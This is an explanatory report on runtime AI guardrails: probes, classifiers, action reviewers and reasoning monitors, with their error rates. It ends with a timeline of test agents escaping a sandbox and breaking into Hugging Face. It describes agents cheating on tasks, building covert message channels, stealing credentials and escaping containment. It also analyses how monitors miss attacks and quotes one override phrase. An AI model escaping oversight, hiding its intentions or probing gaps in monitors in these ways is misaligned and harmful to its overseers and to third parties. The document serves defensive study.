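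The remaining objection is that a model may contain information that does not appear in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer partly solves this problem because it must state its hypotheses in words, and the Predictor's assessment of each one affects the final estimate. An explanation that sounds plausible but does not support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still hold information that it cannot express in language. For that case they rely on the bound, since a hidden process would still need many coordinated errors to do serious damage.

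### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers only harm that arises because the Predictor has developed something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people, hostile inputs, agentic scaffolds, deployments in which several Predictors interact, and mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation.

These exclusions include most of the ways an attacking agent could defeat a guardrail. The agent might use a method absent from the training data, so the Predictor could honestly give a low probability of harm. The agent might also write text to mislead the Predictor. Contextualization should help against crude attempts, because the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words. But an agent could still plant convincing false evidence, and no experiment has yet shown how the Predictor would handle it.

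Some attacks may also not require many coordinated errors. If the guardrail misjudges just one command, that may be enough for an agent to publish a secret key.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges several of these limits and describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In September 2026 LawZero was still developing Scientist AI and had not reported results from a trained Predictor in any of its accounts of the design. It has published experiments on ordinary language models, including one on whether they recognise noise added to their internal activity.

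Bengio and colleagues describe tests that researchers could run before a complete system exists. Researchers could check whether a Predictor gives consistent answers when they translate or paraphrase a statement, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They could also further train an existing language model on contextualized data. This would be much cheaper, but the safety argument would not carry over directly, because it depends on training starting from a random network, and an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

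### Whether the guard could keep pace

The Predictor can answer in a single pass through its network, or more slowly by averaging over the Explainer's hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues compare the two methods to quick intuition and careful reasoning, but give no timings.

Suppose one estimate takes 50 milliseconds. The guardrail needs two estimates for each action, one with the action and one without, and it can compute them in parallel. A single-pass check then delays each action by about 50 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time an agent takes to run a language model between steps.

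Now suppose the guardrail averages over 20 sets of five hypotheses. The Explainer takes a second to write a set, and the Predictor takes 0.3 seconds to judge the five hypotheses and then estimate the harm. The check takes 1.3 seconds if all the sets run in parallel and 26 seconds if they run one after another. It also requires up to 240 estimates instead of two. At a million actions a day, that is up to 240 million estimates instead of 2 million, plus the work of writing the hypotheses.

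A company could use the quick answer for every action and the slow one for the most suspicious 1%, which would require about 4.4 million estimates a day. However, the quick, single-pass answer doesn't include hypotheses that anyone can inspect. If a hidden flaw made the Predictor rate certain attacks as harmless, those attacks would never reach the slow check.

Averaging can also miss rare explanations. Suppose an action is harmful only if someone has tampered with a software package, and the Predictor considers this 2% likely. If the system randomly draws whether tampering occurred in each of 20 sets, tampering will appear at least once in only about a third of its checks. In the rest, the average will leave out the danger. The system would need 149 sets to include tampering in 95% of its checks. Better sampling methods could reduce this number, but a guardrail against rare attacks would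 probably need more computation than one for everyday questions.

The agent has to wait for an inline check, so the main risk is that companies will not accept the delay and expense, and will limit the slow check to so few actions that it loses most of its value.

### Whether the guard must be as intelligent as the agent

The 2025 proposal required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a more intelligent agent could choose an action whose harmful effects the guardrail does not foresee. For example, a weaker guardrail might approve a change to a program without recognising that it opens the program to a later attack. Weights & Biases describes matching the AI's capability as LawZero's ultimate goal.

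The requirement is probably too strict for many actions. A simple program can enforce a rule against sending customer data outside the company, however intelligent the agent is. Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to mathematical systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. Those systems work because the prover has to supply a proof that the verifier can follow. An agent normally supplies only the action, though the company could also require a justification that the guardrail can follow.

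The requirement is more convincing, but harder to meet, where the harm depends on a long chain of consequences. Developers have made agents more capable by letting them act and learn from the results, and consequence invariance rules out training the Predictor this way. Bengio and colleagues argue that the scaffold can run searches and experiments and give the results to the Predictor as context. The Predictor could also learn from records of past experiments. They also argue that the Predictor could in principle retain everything an ordinary language model learns from the same text. But they have not shown that a Predictor trained under these rules would match an agent trained without them.

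LawZero would also have to keep up with each new generation of agents. If a developer released a more capable agent before LawZero finished training a matching Predictor, companies would have to delay the new agent or run it behind a weaker guard. Lu and Bengio combine the Predictor with limits on tools and network connections, independent checks and human approval for some decisions. These controls would still restrict an agent that the Predictor could not fully understand.

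### How a scaffold can bring agency back

A guardrail uses the Predictor to answer a narrow question about an action another system has proposed, but the same Predictor could also help choose actions. Suppose a scaffold detects an intruder and queries the Predictor for the probability that the intruder will still have access in an hour under each of three responses. The Predictor gives 70% if the company waits, 40% if it resets the passwords and 15% if it disconnects the machine. The scaffold disconnects the machine, checks the result and queries the Predictor again.

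Each answer is an honest prediction, but the system as a whole selects actions because of their consequences. If the Explainer also invents new responses, the system can find plans that no programmer wrote, which makes it a defending agent. Its goal is visible in the line of code that picks the lowest probability, but that goal can still be a bad one. For example, disconnecting every machine would remove the intruder most reliably, and the scaffold would do so unless another rule counted the disruption as a harm.

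The other way to turn the predictor into an agent is to keep asking it what an agent would do next. To prevent this, Fornasiere and colleagues propose banning questions about the behaviour of agents in any public version, using another copy of the system to filter them out. A guardrail could not work under such a ban, because it has to forecast what agents will do.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing a non-agentic Predictor may be an agent, and leave the safety of such systems to later work. They place agency in the scaffold so that people can inspect it. To keep the whole defence non-agentic, a company would have to limit the Predictor to deciding whether a proposed action may proceed, and leave every other response to people or prewritten rules.

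## Classifiers that check an AI model's outputs and actions while it runs

Scientist AI is still a design, but AI companies already run simpler detectors on the models they sell. Some stop a chatbot partway through an answer if it starts to explain how to make a weapon. Others check commands before an agent runs them on someone's computer. The developers have published error rates or costs for several of these detectors, which provide some evidence of how well a detector can keep up with a working model.

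### Probes, text classifiers and reviewing models

A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

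A **text classifier** is a separate network, usually a small language model that developers have trained further to return a score. It reads the text the user sees, so it can monitor any model, while a probe works only on the model it was built for.

A **reviewing model** is a general language model that receives a proposed action and written instructions, and decides whether to allow the action. It often reasons in writing before deciding, which makes it the slowest and most expensive of the three.

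The probe is clearly non-agentic, since it only computes a weighted sum and is trained only to match labels. A text classifier also just returns a score, but it usually starts as a general language model that has already learned to imitate people, something Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid in Scientist AI.

Reviewing models are harder to classify as agentic or non-agentic. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer for its coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic also sells as an assistant. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the equivalent reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, as "itself a Codex agent" with a narrower job. This reviewer can run read-only checks to gather missing context, though it rarely does. Both reviewers behave like question-answering tools mainly because the scaffold accepts only a verdict from them. Nobody has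 shown that they lack goals, so their safety depends on limiting what they can do.

Developers also have a reason to give reviewers more freedom. OpenAI found that a code reviewer caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code. This fits Branwen's argument about tools and agents.

### Stopping an answer before it is complete

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two text classifiers that Anthropic built to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of questions and answers on these topics, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

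One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, at every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that makes a model answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

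An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

One apparent success against the prototype was due to a programming error, not a classifier failure. The output classifier flagged the answer, but the error let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. This delay turned an intended inline check into a monitor that acted slightly after the fact.

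### Cascades

A 23.7% increase in cost is a lot for a company that runs a model for millions of people. A cascade reduces it by running a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. The average cost is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive detectors, and e is the share of traffic that the cheap one passes on.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second on everything. They then replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the original cascade's compute.

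The first stage can have a high rate of false alarms, because a flagged exchange is only checked again. But as with Scientist AI's quick and slow answers, attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second.

In the final version, the second stage is a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads each answer with its prompt, since some answers look harmless on their own. For exchanges that reach this stage, the system combines the log-odds scores from the probe and the classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. This worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

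A probe that scores an unfinished answer has a particular difficulty in training. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe a poison. Developers label whole answers, so the paragraph counts once as harmful and once as harmless, which pushes its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token position t a weight in training:

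w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the log-odds of harm averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s in the answer, and τ is a setting left at 1. If z is −4 in the opening and 3 in the dangerous passage, a position in the passage has about 1,100 times the weight of one in the opening, so the probe can keep rating the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm also receives a large weight, so training penalises it heavily.

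The table compares four versions of the system. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
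| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the most convincing result. If the oldest version added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as it did in 2025, the newest adds less than 1%. The newest version's refusal rate was measured over a month when it ran silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, half the rate in the example with a thousand false alarms a day.

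The evidence for better protection is weaker because it rests on so few events. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and has deployed some on Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training them on short prompts and testing them on different kinds of text, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens that were mostly program code. The probes check the user's prompt but not the model's answer.

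Many probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. The table shows error rates for three of these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions to do the same job.

| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
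| Probe averaging all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Averaging a probe's scores across a 900,000-token prompt fails because a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only about one part in 9,000 of the prompt. Taking the highest scores avoids that problem, but in a prompt that long a few tokens will score highly by chance. Using a window of ten neighbouring tokens is a compromise, because they rarely all score highly by chance. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

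The false alarm rates in the table are all for ordinary requests. The rates were much higher for harmless questions about cybersecurity. The ten-token probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. A detector like this would therefore wrongly flag the security staff who defend networks much more often than other users.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The probe's result is final when its score is very low or very high, and only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini. The cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of error overlap. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts sent to Gemini.

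Testers have bypassed all of these classifiers. Kramár and colleagues report that their own methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Checks on what an agent is about to do

Harmful text usually does damage only if a reader acts on it, but an agent's command can do damage immediately. Coding agents used to ask the user for permission before running each risky command. People soon stopped reading these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them.

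In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with a reviewing model. Fixed rules allow changes to files inside the project and actions that only read information. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer. It first gives a single yes-or-no answer, and reasons in writing only if that answer is to block. If an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and may try another way.

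OpenAI's auto-review checks only an agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a typical sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven.

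| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands |
| When it can block | Before actions that fixed rules do not already allow | Before an action that would leave the sandbox |
| Catch rate, agent exceeding its instructions | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
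| Catch rate, attacks and data theft | 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 99.3% of synthetic cases where planted text misled the agent |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | About 0.9% of the actions it reviewed |

The rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to judge which reviewer is better. The 83% is also based on only 52 cases, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

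The companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because the agent might talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of commands, which can contain text planted by an attacker. The reviewer performed worse on the 52 real cases when Anthropic included both. Without this text, however, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

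In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. A more knowledgeable reviewer would not necessarily do better, because the user's words are often ambiguous.

In the cascade, the reviewer's quick first answer missed 6.6% of the real harmful actions but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Written reasoning reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, because the reviewer dropped some correct alarms after reasoning about them.

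Anthropic later compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but this probably does not explain the whole difference.

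Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

Which actions a classifier reviews may matter more than any of these rates. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in a test of 128 ambiguous tasks. Many of the missed actions were changes to files inside the project, which the fixed rules let through without review. Auto-review has a similar gap because it never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

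Neither company's account gives the delay per action. Suppose the quick answer takes half a second and written reasoning takes another five seconds. If 8.5% of actions need both, the average delay is 0.5 + 0.085 × 5, or about 0.9 seconds. A task with 1,000 reviewed actions would then take about 15 minutes longer, which is acceptable for an overnight job but irritating for someone waiting for the result.

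### Monitoring the whole sequence of actions

Reviewers that judge one action at a time can miss plans split into harmless-looking steps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this problem in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only to the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

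OpenAI suspended the model and built a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions and checks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This combines a fast automatic response with a slow human decision, much like a trading halt, and a false alarm causes only a delay.

To test it, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop.

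Other researchers have published little on this. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed 262 papers on testing agentic systems and concluded that developers need to judge whole sequences of actions. They classified only 14 as mainly about whether a system stays reliable over time.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent on a long task may face the same check hundreds of times. If an inline check misses each harmful action with probability m, and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of n harmful attempts gets through is

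1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Repeated attempts make it harder for a classifier to block every harmful action, but easier for an after-the-fact monitor to detect the agent at least once. If attempts are independent, a classifier that misses 1% of harmful actions has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100. A monitor that catches only 1% has the same chance of catching at least one.

The 63% chance of an alarm over 100 harmful actions is less useful than it seems, because the first alarm comes on average at the 100th harmful action, which may be far too late. False alarms also accumulate in the same way. If the monitor also flags 1% of harmless actions, it has a 63% chance of firing during 100 harmless ones, so its alarms don't help distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

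Some published detection rates are higher because the monitor gets several chances to catch each case. OpenAI's auto-review scored 96.1% on a set of difficult cases, but the test counted a case as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of the agent's actions. A case could therefore count as caught even if the reviewer rejected only a minor step and approved the one that did the damage.

The obvious remedy for an inline check is to limit the number of attempts. Claude Code stops relying on the reviewer after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The table gives the probability that a harmful action gets through before such a limit applies, assuming independent errors. The 7% and 17% are auto mode's miss rates in the tests above.

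| Miss rate | Limit of 3 denials | Limit of 20 denials | 100 attempts without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 7% | 20% | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| 17% | 43% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A strict limit on denials greatly improves security, but only if the check is already fairly accurate. It also interrupts legitimate work. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 1,000 reviewed actions will have about four false denials, so a developer cannot end the task at the first denial. When Claude Code reaches its limit in an interactive session, it goes back to asking the user, who may approve the command without reading it.

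These figures all assume that errors are independent, which is as doubtful here as in the mental-health chatbot example. A detector that misses one type of command will usually miss it again. In the extreme case, 1% of attack types always get through and the other 99% never do. An agent that repeats one randomly chosen type 100 times then has a 1% chance of success instead of 63%, but if one attempt gets through, all 100 do. Likewise, the poor alarm has a 1% chance of firing every time and a 99% chance of never firing.

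An agent that varies its attempts comes closer to the original 63%, and may do better if it learns from each denial. If a thousand copies of one agent all happen to use the type of attack that the detector misses, the detector stops none of them.

Correlated errors also limit how much a second detector adds. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected 13.6% of all commands, so they should have caught about 16 of these 116 if their errors were unrelated to auto mode's. They caught only six, probably because some commands looked more harmless than others.

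### Whether separate monitors are bound to fail

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that adding better monitors cannot solve this problem. One of his boundaries encloses everything a system can do, and the other encloses everything its rules cover. Different people usually draw them at different times, so some of the system's abilities fall outside the rules. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, makes three main arguments:

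- Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Never breaks the security policy" is such a property.
- A monitor is a separate system from the one it watches, so the two drift apart as the watched system changes.
- Small gaps add up. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways to act, the chance that at least one of 100 actions falls outside it is 63%, and for 1,000 actions it is 99.996%.

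His remedy is to build systems in which a program cannot act directly. It can only submit a structured request, such as "send this message to this address", to a single component that checks permissions and carries out the request, so every action is checked before it runs. In his measurements, the check added no noticeable delay. The median time was 0.23 milliseconds for a checked action and 0.24 for an unchecked one. By comparison, he notes, a monitoring layer that takes ten milliseconds per action adds ten seconds to a task of 1,000 actions.

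Rice's theorem does not fully support McCann's argument. It shows that no method can judge every program correctly, but a guardrail can refuse anything it cannot verify. A guardrail also judges one proposed action at a time, so it does not have to predict everything a program will ever do. McCann acknowledges that filters avoid the theorem this way, but argues instead that nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough for a filter to always be right. That is true, but it only means that filters will make some errors, and developers can measure and reduce the error rate.

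Like the earlier calculation, the 63% figure is weak because it depends on the assumption that every action is a random draw from all the ways to act. An agent looking for a gap may need only one action outside the covered channels, even though an honest agent may take thousands without leaving them.

McCann's point about coverage holds up much better. File changes in Claude Code and actions inside the Codex sandbox are the sort of uncovered abilities he describes, and a better reviewer still wouldn't check them. But both products also have parts of the structure he recommends, since the reviewer must approve certain actions before they happen. He says that a monitor able to block actions is no longer just a monitor. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI adds fixed network rules, which it says allow expected addresses, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

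A single checkpoint still needs a person or program to judge the requests. It can easily confirm that an agent has permission to change a project's history, but not whether the user wanted the change, which is the question auto mode's reviewer got wrong most often. McCann concedes that his system would enforce a bad policy as strictly as a good one. A guarantee by design can also fail if the software that implements it is flawed, as OpenAI learned when its model escaped from a sandbox in an hour.

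### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text and may find a harmful intention before the model acts on it. According to Winsome Marketing, an OpenAI study with 13 tests found that monitors reading the reasoning did substantially better than those watching only the actions.

OpenAI uses this method on its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reads the full conversation, including the reasoning, the commands and their results, and covers all but 0.1% of the traffic. It reviews interactions up to 30 minutes after they end, so it could help OpenAI find and correct a pattern of bad behaviour, but it could not stop an agent that needed only a few minutes to act.

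The method works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" signal. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the signal was weaker in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Monitors with access to the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for answers of most lengths.

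One likely reason is that Astra is designed to pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Forkast also reports that a measure of how well the model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. A model that can shape its reasoning on request can also leave out whatever a monitor is looking for, though Forkast treats the increase as an improvement.

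OpenAI reports that its evidence that Astra could escape such monitoring comes mostly from tests in which researchers told it to try, and that Astra generally broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. These results make misbehaviour by Astra seem less likely, but no easier to detect.

Critics were more worried about later models. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts expected competitors to copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

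Checks on actions would be less affected. Claude Code's reviewer never reads the agent's reasoning, so concealing intentions there would not help an agent evade it. Probes would also still work in principle, because they use activations rather than text. But the probes that Anthropic and Google have described detect dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To train a probe to detect that an agent intends to disobey its user, developers would need reliable examples of hidden intentions.

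## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what the monitors saw and when people responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers and action reviewers that guard its products, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. Both companies had other monitors, and several detected signs of trouble. The companies have published enough dates and times to show how long people took to respond to those signs.

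The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must write a working attack on a software flaw. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no model had solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It could fetch software packages only from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. Agents stuck on unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could use Artifactory to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

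The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

On 26 May, during earlier training runs, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the shared messages and noticed forbidden internet access. The first containment attempt OpenAI lists was on 5 July, 40 days later.

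On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. Staff traced the sweep to the run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so a port sweep could be mistaken for part of the test, but the message board could not, because the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

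Late on 4 July, Artifactory broke down under the volume of the agents' activity. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They replaced the package store within about five and a half hours of opening a security incident and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders of the incident response still did not know about the message board or its importance, although staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

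At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the new store had come online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They had a new message board by that afternoon. They obtained the first internal credentials from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the attack continued until 13 July. OpenAI lists no alert about any of these events.

The next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was for unusual account activity inside OpenAI. Agents were now attacking the company's own systems, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

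OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while dealing with the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

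The table assigns each delay to the part of the response that mainly caused it. Some of the periods overlap.

| Period | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see messages and internet access in late May, first containment on 5 July | About 40 days | Decision |
| Port-sweep alert on 27 June, first containment on 5 July | 8 days | Decision |
| Security incident opened on 5 July, replacement store online | 5 hours 26 minutes | Execution |
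| Internet access on 8 July, next alert on 19 July | 11.5 days | Detection |
| Alert on 19 July, responders begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Decision, including investigation |
| Responders begin stopping runs, last known version of the research model's family shut down on 29 July | 10 days | Execution |

The time to harm was about 77 hours, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July until Hugging Face's servers first disclosed credentials at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Detection alone took 276 hours, so even an instant decision and shutdown would have come more than a week too late.

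By contrast, the port-sweep alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the sighting in May more than six weeks before it. A faster detector would have added little to these earlier warnings. As with Knight Capital's ignored emails, the company had the information, but no one used it to stop the system.

Waiting caused another problem, because OpenAI was still training the research model. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing infrastructure and had reinforced their use of improvised channels to collaborate. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was available. Replacing the package store closed the known routes but did not undo what the model had learned.

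### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

The agents entered Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. They ran their first command on one of its servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday. Within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a combination of language-model triage and correlation with exposing the attack. Security software produces a stream of signals, such as unusual logins or unexpected connections, and nearly all of them are harmless. A language model read these signals and picked out the likely threats. Correlation then linked related signals.

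A simple calculation shows why the second step matters. Suppose an intruder controls one in 10,000 accounts, and each of four kinds of weak signal is ten times as common on an intruder's account as on any other. One signal raises the odds that an account is the intruder's to about 1 in 1,000, which is too low to justify waking anyone up. If the signals are independent, all four on the same account raise the odds to about even. The real odds would be lower, because the signals are often related. A software update, for example, can set off several at once.

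Hugging Face's system correlated the signals from the attack, but late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July, reports that several security layers had produced signals during the attack. The system did not raise their alert level as it should have, so nobody saw them as parts of one intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, gives a similar explanation in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. He writes that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

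In its disclosure of Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" but gave no hour. If that means Monday 13 July, detection came at least 43 hours after the first disclosure of credentials, when the agents had already taken about 94% of the actions that Hugging Face later recovered. The security team cut the agents' network access the same day, and the last recovered action dates from 14:14 UTC, so deciding to cut access and doing it would have taken at most a little over 14 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts were part of the problem.

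Containment was mostly ordinary security work. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Lee reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell whether code was left over from the benchmark or was real malware. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials and servers that staff can rebuild from a known state among the measures that worked.

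These responses did not require knowing what each agent was planning. Replacing a password disables every stolen copy, whichever agent holds it. But this achieves little if an intruder can still read the new password, so the team also had to remove the agents' access.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and reached five datasets containing solutions to security challenges. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it publishes for users.

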